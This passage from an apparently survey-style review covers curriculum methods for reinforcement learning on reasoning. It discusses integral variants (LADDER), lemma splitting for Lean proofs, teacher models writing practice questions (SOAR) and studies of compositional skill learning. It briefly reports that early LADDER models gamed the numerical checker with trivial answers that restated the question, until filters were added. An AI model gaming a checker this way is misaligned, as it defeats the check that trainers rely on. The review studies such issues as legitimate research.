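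SCRL's lists of questions raise the same concern, since they reveal part of the solution. Here too, the skill transferred to benchmark tests, which did not include the lists. During training, the model also solved a larger share of the original problems without the list than a model trained with GRPO did with the same number of attempts.

### Where the solution comes from

All these methods need a correct solution before training starts. For SCRL, the solution matters more than the model that turns it into questions. Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the question writer lowered the average over five benchmarks from 44.2% to 43.0%, still above GRPO's 40.3%. The smaller model only had to break up a solution it already had. Jiang and colleagues list the cost of an outside model and the need for checkable answers as limitations, but not the need for a solution.

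The solution can come from the base model itself instead of a person or a stronger model. Setlur and colleagues sampled their base model until it had produced one correct solution to each problem, including problems on which it had failed 512 times. Even counting the computation spent on sampling, their method reached the same training accuracy about twice as fast as the best alternative. Solution openings from a different model worked about as well. But sampling cannot supply a solution when the pass rate is vanishingly small.

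Later methods use solutions in other ways. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes turning a verified solution into two or three independent problems that teach the skills needed for the original problem. To test whether these problems help, a model attempts the original after seeing them with their solutions. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) extends separate credit for each part of an answer to Python programs.

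*SCOPE-RL* (2026) needs only the problem and its final answer, not a worked solution. Its question writer has to find the intermediate answers itself, which makes errors more likely. When no one knows the final answer, the easier tasks have to come from the problem alone, as they do in methods where a model writes its own practice problems.

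## Easier tasks written by a model: integrals, lemmas and practice questions

SCRL starts from a worked solution, and E2H Reasoner from a data set that already contains easy problems. If neither exists, a language model can write the easier tasks. But some of these tasks are harder than intended, impossible or paired with a wrong answer, so training needs a way to tell which ones are good. A numerical calculation can check the answers to integrals, and a proof checker can check formal proofs. Ordinary mathematics questions have no such check, so one method judges them by whether practice on them helps a model solve hard problems whose answers are known.

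### Simpler versions of an integral

Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, had a model write simpler variants of indefinite integrals. Integrating a function f means finding a function F whose derivative is f. For the target ∫ x² cos x dx, two levels of variants could look like this:

| Level | Integral | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | ∫ x² cos x dx | x² sin x + 2x cos x − 2 sin x |
| First variant | ∫ x cos x dx | x sin x + cos x |
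| Second variant | ∫ cos x dx | sin x |

The integral of cos x is a textbook formula. The integral of x cos x requires using integration by parts once, which replaces the integral of a product with a simpler integral: ∫ x cos x dx = x sin x − ∫ sin x dx = x sin x + cos x. The target requires using the same rule twice, so a model that can reliably apply it once is much more likely to sample a correct solution.

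LADDER builds a tree of such variants. The model writes several simpler versions of each integral, then simpler versions of those, down to at most three levels. When Simonds and Yoshiyama just asked for easier versions, the results were repetitive, so they had the model first list possible changes, such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator. In each prompt, they suggested three to five randomly chosen changes from this list and asked for ten variants. They also varied the sampling temperature and told the model to think like a particular mathematician, such as Euler or Gauss.

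A program checks each answer numerically, so almost any integral the model writes can be used without a reference answer. The program picks five random points between −10 and 10 and takes an interval of length 0.1 around each. On every interval, the numerical integral of the function must match the change in the proposed antiderivative to within 1%. For x cos x on the interval from 0.95 to 1.05, the numerical integral is about 0.054. The correct antiderivative, x sin x + cos x, also rises by 0.054, whereas x sin x − cos x rises by 0.222 and fails.

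At first, models could pass the check with trivial answers, such as one that still contained the integral sign and so only restated the question. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject these.

The variants were not always easier, as the paper's own example shows:

∫ (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) dx → ∫ x²/(x⁴ + 1) dx → ∫ 1/(x² + 1) dx → ∫ 1/x² dx

The first denominator equals (x² + 1)², so the original integral simplifies to ∫ 1/(x² + 1) dx, which is identical to its second-level variant. The first-level variant is much harder than the original, because solving it requires factoring x⁴ + 1 and gives a sum of logarithms and arctangents. Simonds and Yoshiyama counted about 8% of the variants as unsolvable because a symbolic algebra program took more than five seconds on them, and they report that many more were harder than the integrals they came from. Such variants mostly earned no reward,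 so they wasted computation but did not distort the training.

### How much the variants helped

The main experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 110 integrals that GPT-4o could solve but the base model could not. Ten were for training and 100 for testing. The model wrote about 500 variants of each training integral.

| Method | Accuracy on the 100 test integrals |
|---|---|
| Base model, one attempt | 1% |
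| Base model, ten attempts | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning on the ten original integrals | At most 3%, then 0% within 30 updates |
| Reinforcement learning on the variants | 82% |

Only five of the 5,000 variants exactly matched a test problem, so overlap explains little of the gain. The published algorithm trains on all the variants as a single set, with no specified order of difficulty, so the difficulty levels probably worked in the same way as the unordered mixture of star graphs.

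The two training runs differed in variety as well as difficulty, since one used ten integrals and the other used thousands. Training on thousands of integrals as hard as the originals would separate the two effects, but that run would probably struggle too. If the base model had a 1% chance of solving each integral, ten attempts at each would have solved about 10% of them, but they solved only 2%. Its few successes must have come from one or two problems, with pass rates near zero on the rest.

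Simonds and Yoshiyama then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 9,000 variants of problems from past qualifying exams for the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. They used only two levels of variants because those at the third level were trivial. On the 20 questions of the 2025 exam, the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 73%.

Test-time reinforcement learning generated about 800 variants of each question the model still got wrong, trained the model on them for another 100 updates, and then restored the original weights before the next question. This raised the score to 90%, which means three to four more questions solved. However, a question counted as solved if any answer during those updates passed the numerical check. The method did better than 100 ordinary attempts per question, but it used far more computation because every update involved a whole batch of rollouts.

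The same procedure solved none of these questions when it started from the base model instead of the LADDER-trained one. Variants of a very hard question may be too hard for a model that has not practised on easier integrals.

### Lemmas that a proof checker can confirm

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. It accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so the reward for a long proof is usually sparse. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, made hard theorems more approachable by splitting them into lemmas, which are smaller statements on the way to the final result. To prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, for example, one could use these lemmas:

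1. n³ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1).
2. n³ − n is divisible by 2, because two neighbouring numbers always include an even one.
3. n³ − n is divisible by 3, because three consecutive numbers always include a multiple of 3.
4. Any number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6.

DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion weights, plans the proof in ordinary language and writes an outline in Lean. The outline states each lemma but leaves its proof blank. A specialised prover with 7 billion weights then fills in the blanks one at a time and can use the earlier lemmas in each proof. If it fills in every blank, the outline becomes a complete proof of the theorem.

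A bad outline wastes computation but puts no false proof into the training data, because Lean checks every proof. The prover cannot prove a false lemma, and proving lemmas that are true but irrelevant still leaves it without a proof of the theorem.

Each lemma also becomes a practice problem in two versions, an easier one that lets the prover assume the earlier lemmas and a harder one that does not. For example, lemma 3 needs only a short argument about consecutive numbers if the prover can assume lemma 1, but otherwise the prover has to find the factorisation itself.

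Ren and colleagues collected hundreds of theorems that the small prover failed to prove as a whole but solved lemma by lemma. They combined each finished proof with DeepSeek-V3's informal plan and fine-tuned a 671-billion-parameter model on the results. They then trained it with GRPO only on theorems it could already sometimes prove, with 32 attempts per theorem. Early in this stage, they penalised proofs that left out the planned lemmas, which improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

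On 244 competition and textbook problems used in training, DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 90.2%. On 244 separate test problems, the final model solved 61.9% with one attempt, 82.4% with 32 and 88.9% with 8,192. Ren and colleagues did not compare this with a model trained without the lemmas, so we cannot tell from these scores how much the lemmas contributed. The hundreds of theorems that the prover could solve only in pieces are more direct evidence that splitting them helped.

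A model almost a hundred times larger than the prover wrote the plans here, so the prover was not teaching itself. The choice of planner may matter less than expected. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how much a student model benefits from intermediate results written by another model. It reports that the outcome stayed the same for 83–87% of problem families when a second model wrote the intermediate results, and for 85% when the steps were four times finer.

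### AlphaProof's variants of a single problem

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that also writes proofs in Lean, was initially trained on about 80 million statements that a program had translated into Lean, according to Nature Asia (2025). For the most difficult problems, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues added test-time reinforcement learning on millions of variants of those problems (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). Course slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai compare this to how people first solve a simpler version of a problem to find the reasoning they need for the full proof.

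A variant only has to be useful practice for finding the final proof, whereas a lemma has to fit into that proof. Lean can check a proof of any variant, so the system can generate huge numbers of variants without reference solutions.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems, a result Google DeepMind (2024) described as silver-medal standard. Boulay and colleagues note that people had translated the problems into Lean by hand and that the system needed several days. The Olympiad score alone is not enough to determine how much the variants contributed.

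### Rewarding a teacher for its student's progress

When a model writes a mathematics question and its answer, there is usually no tool like Lean or numerical integration to check whether the question makes sense or the answer is right. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, instead measured whether the questions were useful. Their method, SOAR, uses two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a teacher that writes questions and a student that practises on them. The teacher never sees the hard problems. Its prompt only lists broad topics, such as algebra and geometry, and asks for an original question with an answer.

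One round of the teacher's training works as follows:

1. The teacher writes 256 questions with answers, divided into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the student train on each set for ten updates.
3. Each trained student attempts 64 hard problems with known answers. The reward for a set is the average gain in accuracy over the student before this practice.
4. A policy-gradient update makes the questions from the better sets more likely, and the students return to their starting point.

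The advantage of a set is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. If the four sets raise the number of hard problems solved by 0, 1, 0 and 3, their advantages are −1.33, 0, −1.33 and +2.67. Every question in a set receives the same advantage, so a useless question in a good set is reinforced along with the rest.

When the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, a student trained on the best set becomes the new starting point, and the program saves that set. The teacher must then find questions that help a slightly better student. Solving one extra problem out of 64 would exceed the threshold, so Sundaram and colleagues average over several students. The saved sets contained up to 256 questions in total.

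To test these questions, the researchers trained new students on them together with hard problems from MATH and from HARP, a collection of contest problems. The base model had failed each hard problem in all 128 attempts. They also tested whether questions developed for one collection helped on another. The table shows the share of separate hard test problems solved at least once in 32 attempts:

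| Training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Hard problems and SOAR questions | 18.9% | 12.3% | 12.0% |
| Hard problems and 128 ordinary MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |

The OlympiadBench result uses questions that the teacher developed for HARP. On all three collections, training with the model's questions worked clearly better than training on hard problems alone, and on HARP it worked as well as using 128 human-written problems.

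The student still failed most of the time. With one attempt per problem, its accuracy on the hard MATH problems was 1.7%, compared with 0.5% after direct training. Before any training, the base model solved 7.5% of these problems when given 32 new attempts at each. At that rate, a batch of eight problems with 32 rollouts each contains at least one success about 46% of the time, so direct training had a weak signal to learn from.

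SOAR also requires a lot of computation. Training a teacher took 32 processors for 48 to 60 hours, while training a student took eight processors for about 12 hours, so the search for questions used 16 to 20 times as much computation. As a control, Sundaram and colleagues quadrupled the number of rollouts per problem in direct training on MATH, which raised the 32-attempt score from 9.6% to 12.4%. This suggests that extra computation alone is not enough, but the control used far less computation than SOAR.

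After training, the teacher was no better than the base model at solving the hard problems itself, so the ability to write helpful questions seems partly separate from the ability to solve the hard problems. The untrained teacher could write equally helpful questions, but less reliably. In her slides, *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, Sundaram mentions newer results with an 8-billion-parameter model that are consistent with these findings.

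### Useful questions with wrong answers

Many of SOAR's early questions were ordinary school exercises. One was to find the area of a 1-metre-wide path around a garden measuring 15 by 8 metres, and the teacher's answer of 50 square metres is correct. Later questions contained more equations and were often flawed. One was to find x in x³ − y³ = (2x + 3y)y², with the answer given as 3, although x depends on y and the question gives no value for y.

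Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the questions. They also calculated a diversity score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contains. For comparison, they trained other teachers with a "learnability" reward, which depends only on how often the student solves the questions, not on its progress on the hard problems.

| Source of questions | Well posed | Correct answer | Diversity score |
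|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 53.6% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Teacher with learnability reward | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 |
| SOAR's saved questions | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 |

The learnability teachers gave correct answers more often than SOAR's teachers, but their questions helped less. The 32-attempt score on MATH was 14.1% with their questions and 18.9% with SOAR's. The researchers conclude that clear and varied questions matter more than correct answers.

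Another explanation is that most of the improvement came from the questions with correct answers. The student earns a large reward for matching the teacher's answer and a small one for using the required format. If the teacher's answer is wrong and the student never gives it, nearly all properly formatted rollouts earn the same small reward, so the question has almost no effect. A third of the 128 to 256 questions, or about 40 to 85, still had correct answers. Training on those alone would show whether the others contributed anything.

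Some independent evidence suggests that a flawed example can be useful. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) studies self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a worked solution. A solution with a planted error that changed the final answer worked at least as well as the correct one. But self-distillation passes on the copy's style of reasoning, whereas SOAR rewards the student for matching the given answer, so errors could do more damage in SOAR.

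*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains tutoring models by rewarding what a simulated student learns. It concludes that this is the right goal but not sufficient alone, because under some measures of learning the reward can favour a tutor that just tells the student the answer. The training therefore sets three conditions on how to measure learning.

### Keeping questions varied, relevant and checkable

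Learnability rewards are popular because they rule out trivial and impossible questions without needing any hard target problems. But they don't ensure that the questions are relevant to the target or different from each other. The low diversity score of 10.8 shows that a teacher can keep earning this reward by writing many versions of a few ideas.

SOAR discourages trivial questions in a different way, by rewarding the teacher for the student's progress on hard problems. A student learns nothing from a question it already solves every time, so such a question earns the teacher no reward.

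The comparison between the two rewards has limits. Sundaram and colleagues trained only three learnability teachers, and the poor average owes much to one whose questions produced little or no progress. Their particular reward also favoured rather hard questions. If the student solved a question in a share s of 32 attempts, the teacher earned 1 − s, or nothing if every attempt failed. For a true pass rate p, the average reward is

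1 − p − (1 − p)³²

which is highest at a pass rate of about 11%. The researchers' web page on SOAR describes the aim as about 50%. A reward that really peaked there might have worked better.

*Can Teacher-Generated Curriculum Strategies Improve LLM Reasoning?*, a small student project by Malhotra, Rivera and Dudek at Stanford, supports the idea that relevance matters as well as difficulty. The students used a teacher model to produce easier examples for Countdown. The curriculum did not solve the task, but the most useful examples gave practice in intermediate calculations that the target required, rather than simply being the easiest. They recommend using a symbolic solver or another checker to produce cleaner data.

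Other recent methods give the teacher less freedom. *Frontier Learning* uses programs to generate the problems and searches for settings that suit the model's current ability. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), the teacher adjusts hints on existing problems. When it raised the hint level from 25 to 45 or 50 on problems where every attempt had failed, the student solved about 55–60% of them at least once the next time. These successes could come from the extra hints rather than from learning, so the teacher also monitors the student's results on 200 separate problems without hints.

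A language model can also replace the checker. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator model reads a solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the probability it gives to "Yes". On GSM8K's grade-school problems, this reward raised accuracy about as fast as a reward based on the true answers. Those problems are easy for an evaluator, but on problems it cannot solve, its judgement may be no more reliable than the answers it checks. SOAR avoids this risk by measuring progress on problems with known answers, but it needs hundreds of them, while LADDER can check new integrals without known answers.

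## Data-structure tasks: training the parts separately

In LADDER and SOAR, models practise on complete problems. A simpler plan is to list the basic operations that a task requires, train the model on each one separately and expect it to combine them. Single operations are appealing as sub-tasks because they have short answers, are easy to check and often have a high pass rate. Yu He and colleagues tested this plan in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using tasks about data structures, the standard ways programs organise data. Models that practised single operations got better at those but barely improved on sequences of them, whereas models that practised sequences did well on both. Other researchers have also found that practising the parts is not enough, but they disagree about what a model needs before reinforcement learning can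 teach it to combine them.

### Single operations and sequences

The main tests use five structures. An array is an ordered list. A binary search tree keeps smaller values to the left of each entry and larger ones to the right. A heap keeps its smallest value at the top. A hash map stores entries in numbered buckets, and a Bloom filter represents a set by counts at several positions. The basic operations are insertion and deletion.

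In a single-operation problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the array [1, 2, 3]. Positions are counted from 0, so the answer is [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a sequence problem, the model might then have to delete the entry at position 0, which leaves [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The reward is 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise.

He and colleagues trained one copy of each base model on single operations and another on sequences of operations, using GRPO and the same number of updates. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and each run had 30 updates, with five rollouts on each of 128 problems per update, or 19,200 rollouts. Training problems had sizes from 5 to 10, and test problems had sizes up to 30. The size is the number of entries in the structure and, for a sequence, also the number of operations.

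### Three ways to combine operations

The simplest combination repeats one operation. Inserting 5, 2 and 8 into an empty search tree puts 5 at the top, 2 to its left and 8 to its right. Each insertion depends on the tree produced by the earlier ones, so one mistake can make every later result wrong. Training on single insertions only slightly improved performance on sequences of them, while training on sequences improved performance on both.

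The second kind uses several operations in a row, as in the array example, so the model also has to switch between them. Training on single operations improved performance on sequences little or not at all, and how often a sequence switched operations made little difference. Training on sequences clearly improved performance on them and left the model about as good at single operations as a model trained only on those. The researchers tested OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on this second kind and found the same pattern.

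In the third kind, the work branches and then merges. A segment tree repeatedly halves a list until single numbers remain, then combines the results. Suppose the goal is the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in [3, −2, 4, −1]. The best sums within the two halves are 3 and 4, but the best overall is 3 − 2 + 4 = 5, which crosses the middle. To find it, the model must add the best sum ending at the right edge of the left half (1) to the best sum starting at the left edge of the right half (4). It has to keep the results from one half while it works on the other.

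All the models were nearly perfect at the single steps of this task. On whole trees, the model trained on single steps did little better than the base model, and its accuracy soon fell to almost zero as the lists grew. The model trained on whole trees did much better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply.

The segment-tree results show that a model can do every part well and still fail the whole task. But they are a poor test of *training* on the parts. At a pass rate of 98%, only about 10% of groups of five attempts contain both successes and failures, so GRPO would have changed the model very little.

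The other comparisons also give sequences an advantage, because the same number of updates provides more practice when each rollout covers ten operations instead of one. Sequences also lead to larger structures. An array that starts with ten entries has twenty after ten insertions, whereas the single-operation problems started with ten at most. Training on more single operations, with larger structures, would show how much of the gap comes from combining operations.

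### How small errors add up

He et al. give two reasons for the asymmetry. The first is that errors compound, as in the h1 chains. If a model is 95% accurate on each operation and its errors are independent, it gets 30 operations in a row right only 21% of the time.

The other reason is that isolated problems may seldom show the model the situations that arise in the middle of a sequence. The paper combines both effects in one formula:

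chance of failing the sequence ≤ C × average error on single operations

Each situation has a ratio, which is its probability summed over all the steps of a correct sequence, divided by its probability in single-operation training. C is the largest of these ratios. For a sequence of T operations, C is at least T, and it equals T only if situations appear in training in the same proportions as in the sequences.

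Suppose one situation makes up 10% of the steps in a 30-step sequence but only 1% of the single-operation problems. Its ratio is 30 × 0.10 / 0.01 = 300. A model with an average error of 0.1% on the single-operation problems could therefore still fail on 30% of sequences.

An extreme case shows that the formula can't be improved in general. A model adds the numbers 1 to 100 to a list in order and makes a mistake only on the last one. Its error rate is 1% across the 100 steps tested separately, but it fails the complete sequence every time.

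When branches merge, the model may also have to choose among several possible operations, which it never has to do in an isolated problem. The formula then gives no guarantee, even for a model that makes no mistakes on single operations.

Transfer in the other direction, from sequences to single operations, is easier because every sequence begins with a single operation. If an error in that operation always makes the final result wrong, a model that fails 20% of sequences gets the first operation wrong at most 20% of the time. This limit applies only to operations that resemble those at the start of a sequence.

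Both results apply to a fixed model, not to how it changes during training. The first is only an upper limit on failure, so it explains why transfer can fail but does not prove that it must. It also assumes that an operation is no harder inside a long problem than alone, which the h1 experiments with chained word problems showed to be optimistic. If coverage is the main difficulty, training on single-operation problems that start from typical mid-sequence states should narrow the gap, but the paper does not test this.

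### New operations and tool calls

Practice on combined tasks also carried over to search trees and graphs shaped differently from those in training. It helped only modestly when the test needed something new, such as sorting points by two coordinates or recognising a search-tree problem in a story about clinic appointments. For sequences, fine-tuning on worked solutions did well only at the trained sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply on longer problems, where reinforcement learning did better.

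He and colleagues then ran a pilot study on tool calls, the structured messages a model sends to other programs, such as a weather service. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 user requests that needed one call, and another on 300 that needed several. They tested both on 100 requests that needed one call and 200 that needed several. The model trained on single calls did poorly on requests that needed several, while the other did well on both kinds.

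The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary. Training ran for 30 updates of 128 problems, so each example came up about 13 times, which makes narrow habits likely. The calls also don't depend on one another's results, as when a request for the weather in Paris and Rome takes two calls. A model that had learned to write exactly one call would fail every such request, whether or not it could carry a result from one step to the next. The pilot therefore doesn't test the workflows that make tool use difficult, in which one result determines the next call.

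### Learning to combine from pairs

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine what it knows if the training problems require it. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another adds the string's mirror image to its end. Applied to "hello" in that order, they give "helo" and then "helooleh". In the opposite order, they give "helloolleh" and then "heloleh", so the model has to apply nested functions in the right order.

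Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the functions one at a time through rejection fine-tuning. The model answered questions with the definitions in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, which made it memorise what each function name does. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the prompts showed only the names. The researchers used some functions for this stage and kept the others for testing, so the model knew the test functions but had never practised combining them.

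After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems, but fewer than 25% of pairs and almost none of the longer chains. If its errors on the two functions in a pair had been independent, it would have solved about 81% of pairs. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had never trained on chains of either length.

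Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs improved accuracy on chains of three by less than one point. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* likewise found that this kind of fine-tuning helped a small network at first but the gains then levelled off, while reinforcement learning enabled the network to solve problems it had rarely solved before.

Yuan and colleagues also had another language model classify the mistakes on chains of three functions. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the answers ignored the combination entirely, for example by applying only one function, and over 35% misread the nesting. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answer ignored the combination. The model solved 28.1% of the problems, and in 55% of its answers it followed the structure but applied a function wrongly.

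The benefit carried over to a different task, Countdown. The researchers taught a copy of the model the basic Countdown skills, then trained it with reinforcement learning only on the string functions. Accuracy on three-number puzzles was 17% before reinforcement learning, 20% after practice on single functions and 35% after practice on a mixture of single functions and pairs. A model that practiced the string functions without first learning the Countdown skills failed completely. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the ability to combine skills transfers to a new task when the model already has the basic skills for that task. A more general habit, such as working through every step before answering, could also produce this result.

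On chains of five, the trained model's lead over the model before reinforcement learning grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts, which they see as further evidence of a new skill. But as with the longest h1 chains, moderate gains in the reliability of each step can also produce a widening lead.

### A case that needed worked examples first

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) came to a different conclusion. Their problems use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where counting returns to 0 after 10, so 9 + 3 = 1. Each problem gives the numbers new symbols, which keeps the model from relying on memorised sums.

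In a composed problem, the answer to one part is used in the next. For example, in arithmetic modulo 11, part one might ask which number x gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The answer is 3, because 5 × 3 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Part two could then ask for 9 + x, which is 12, or 1 modulo 11.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions to ordinary problems with two to five steps. For one version, they also included worked examples of two-part compositions. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on compositions with three to five parts. The version trained on two-part examples improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, even though it had learned the individual skills. They conclude that reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine skills but, in their setting,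 does not create it. They note that this is in tension with the string-function results.

Practice on shorter problems did not help with longer ones here either. One model had learned to solve every problem by working backwards from the result. Its accuracy on problems with six to nine steps was 24.5% before reinforcement learning, 18.4% after practice on problems with two to five steps, and 50.8% after practice on problems with six to nine.

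### Mathematical skills that did not combine

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with 1,000 training problems to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each mathematical skill in a pair separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. The separate skills often improved a great deal. For instance, accuracy on puzzles about rotated polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. The gain on most combined problems was about 6 points or less, and there was no gain on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots.

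The paper's example of that last pair shows why the test is demanding. In training, the model finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, in separate problems, the real roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so finding the real roots of both polynomials does not reveal it. A solver has to divide one polynomial by another or spot the common factor, and neither training task directly teaches this. A model that fails may therefore lack this skill as well as the ability to combine the skills it was trained on.

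The model had not mastered all the separate skills either. Its accuracy on pattern-matching problems rose only from 6% to 22%, so it still had little pattern-matching skill to build on.

The model did learn to combine some pairs of skills, and for the best two pairs its score on the joint problems rose by 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced either skill in these pairs with a related one, the gain shrank substantially, and replacing both often removed or reversed it. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills only if the skills fit together closely and the model has practised them enough.

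### Which combinations a model learns first

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) argue in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that chains of functions do not separate the ability to repeat a known procedure more times from the ability to arrange known operations in a new way. They use Countdown to separate the two, because each solution is an expression with a definite structure. For example, 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) makes 24 from 6, 1, 3 and 4. Its pattern is A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), with one number to the left of the main operation and three to the right.

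The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. Ordinary puzzle generators produce far more sums than complicated expressions, so the researchers made all patterns about equally common. Given 32 attempts at each larger puzzle, the trained models solved 68–75% of those with five numbers and 41–45% of those with six.

To test new arrangements without changing the size, the researchers removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from the training data, along with every four-number pattern built from it. The base model could already write such expressions but very rarely used them on puzzles they would solve. Training on the other patterns taught the smallest model to use the removed ones correctly, first the three-number pattern and then the four-number ones.

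The structure of a solution also affected how reliably the models used it. The table shows how often a final answer with a given four-number structure was correct:

| Model and main operation | Three numbers left, one right | Two on each side | One left, three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, subtraction | 81% | 92% | 73% |
| 1.5 billion weights, division | 77% | 88% | 61% |
| 7 billion weights, subtraction | 84% | 90% | 86% |
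| 7 billion weights, division | 83% | 91% | 80% |

Balanced expressions were the easiest, and the models learned them first. The smallest model had the most trouble with expressions whose complicated part comes last. Park and colleagues call this a "lookahead bottleneck", because the model has to write the first number and the main operation before the part that makes them useful. A model can work out that part in its reasoning before it writes the answer, so the order of writing may not be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning on worked solutions did not produce the same order of learning, which suggests the order depends on reinforcement learning as well as on the puzzles.

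Formal proofs provide weaker evidence of the same effect. Among proofs that split into two sub-proofs, those in which the longer sub-proof came last made up 35% of a prover's fine-tuning data and 29% of its output after reinforcement learning. The researchers had no access to the version of the model between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the change may have other causes.

A large difference in scale may explain why the Countdown results seem to conflict with those for segment trees, which are also balanced but were the hardest of the data-structure tasks. A balanced four-number expression joins two small results once, whereas a segment tree over 30 numbers needs 29 merges, each combining two sets of four values.

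### Differences that could explain the results

The experiments differ in what the model practised during reinforcement learning and in what the test required:

| Study | Practised with reinforcement learning | Result on combined problems |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Single operations | Little or no gain on sequences |
| He and colleagues | Sequences of 5 to 10 operations | Gains, including on longer sequences |
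| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Almost no success on chains of three or more |
| Yuan and colleagues | Pairs of functions | About 30% on chains of three |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Chains of three to five parts | Gains only after worked two-part examples |
| Sun and colleagues | Separate mathematical skills | Small gains or none for most pairs |
| Park and colleagues | Three- and four-number expressions | Correct use of patterns left out of training |

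Practising skills separately has generally done little to teach models to combine them. Models trained this way did not learn to combine operations, string functions or most pairs of mathematical skills, and in the h1 experiments they barely improved on chained word problems. The bouncing-ball programs in the Manufactoria study are an exception, because the model often combined features it had practised separately. But each of those training problems already required a complete simulation, so the model could add a second feature by extending a program whose overall structure it knew.

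Yuan and colleagues attribute the *OMEGA* result to the lack of combined problems in training. That is probably part of the reason, but the polynomial example suggests that some tests also required skills the model had not practised.

The papers disagree about whether a model needs worked examples of composition before reinforcement learning. One important difference between their experiments is the length of the training problems. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, the shortest possible combination, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three or more parts. The string model also had some success from the start. At its 5% pass rate on chains of three, 56% of groups of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures, and pairs are easier.

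The chance of guessing correctly also differs. With only 11 possible answers, a random guess is right 9% of the time, so 53% of groups of eight random guesses would contain both right and wrong answers. GRPO would then reinforce whatever reasoning preceded a lucky guess, much as in the two-chain path-finding task that Ran-Milo and colleagues analysed. A transformed string is very hard to guess, so a correct answer is much better evidence of correct reasoning.

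The earlier fine-tuning may also matter. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained their model for up to 20 passes over about 2,000 solutions written to a fixed template, which could have made it less likely to try a different approach on an unfamiliar kind of problem. The string model's fine-tuning made two passes over about 116,000 of the model's own answers. The string model was also more than five times as large, and its reinforcement learning used 50,000 problems instead of about 1,000 and did not penalize drifting from the starting model.

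Any of these differences could explain the conflict. The most direct test would be to take the arithmetic model that had seen no compositions and add two-part problems to its reinforcement learning. If it then learned to combine the parts, the obstacle was the jump to three or more parts, and worked examples are only one way to overcome it.

Practicing skills separately may still be useful preparation. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two kinds of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning on combined problems. About 18,000 examples of two separate skills prepared the model well, while the same number of combined examples did not. Once the model had the separate skills, it could learn to combine them from less than 10% of the combined data. However, the separate examples had as many reasoning steps as the combined ones, so they also gave practice in chaining steps within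 one skill.

He and colleagues did not test this order, since they trained each model on either single operations or sequences. They recommend prioritising multi-step tasks over isolated drills. But if the model almost never solves the target task, training on full-length sequences would again leave almost no successes to reinforce. Pairs of operations are then a better place to start, because they are the shortest tasks that require combining operations.

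## Models whose pre-training data are known: how far reinforcement learning reaches

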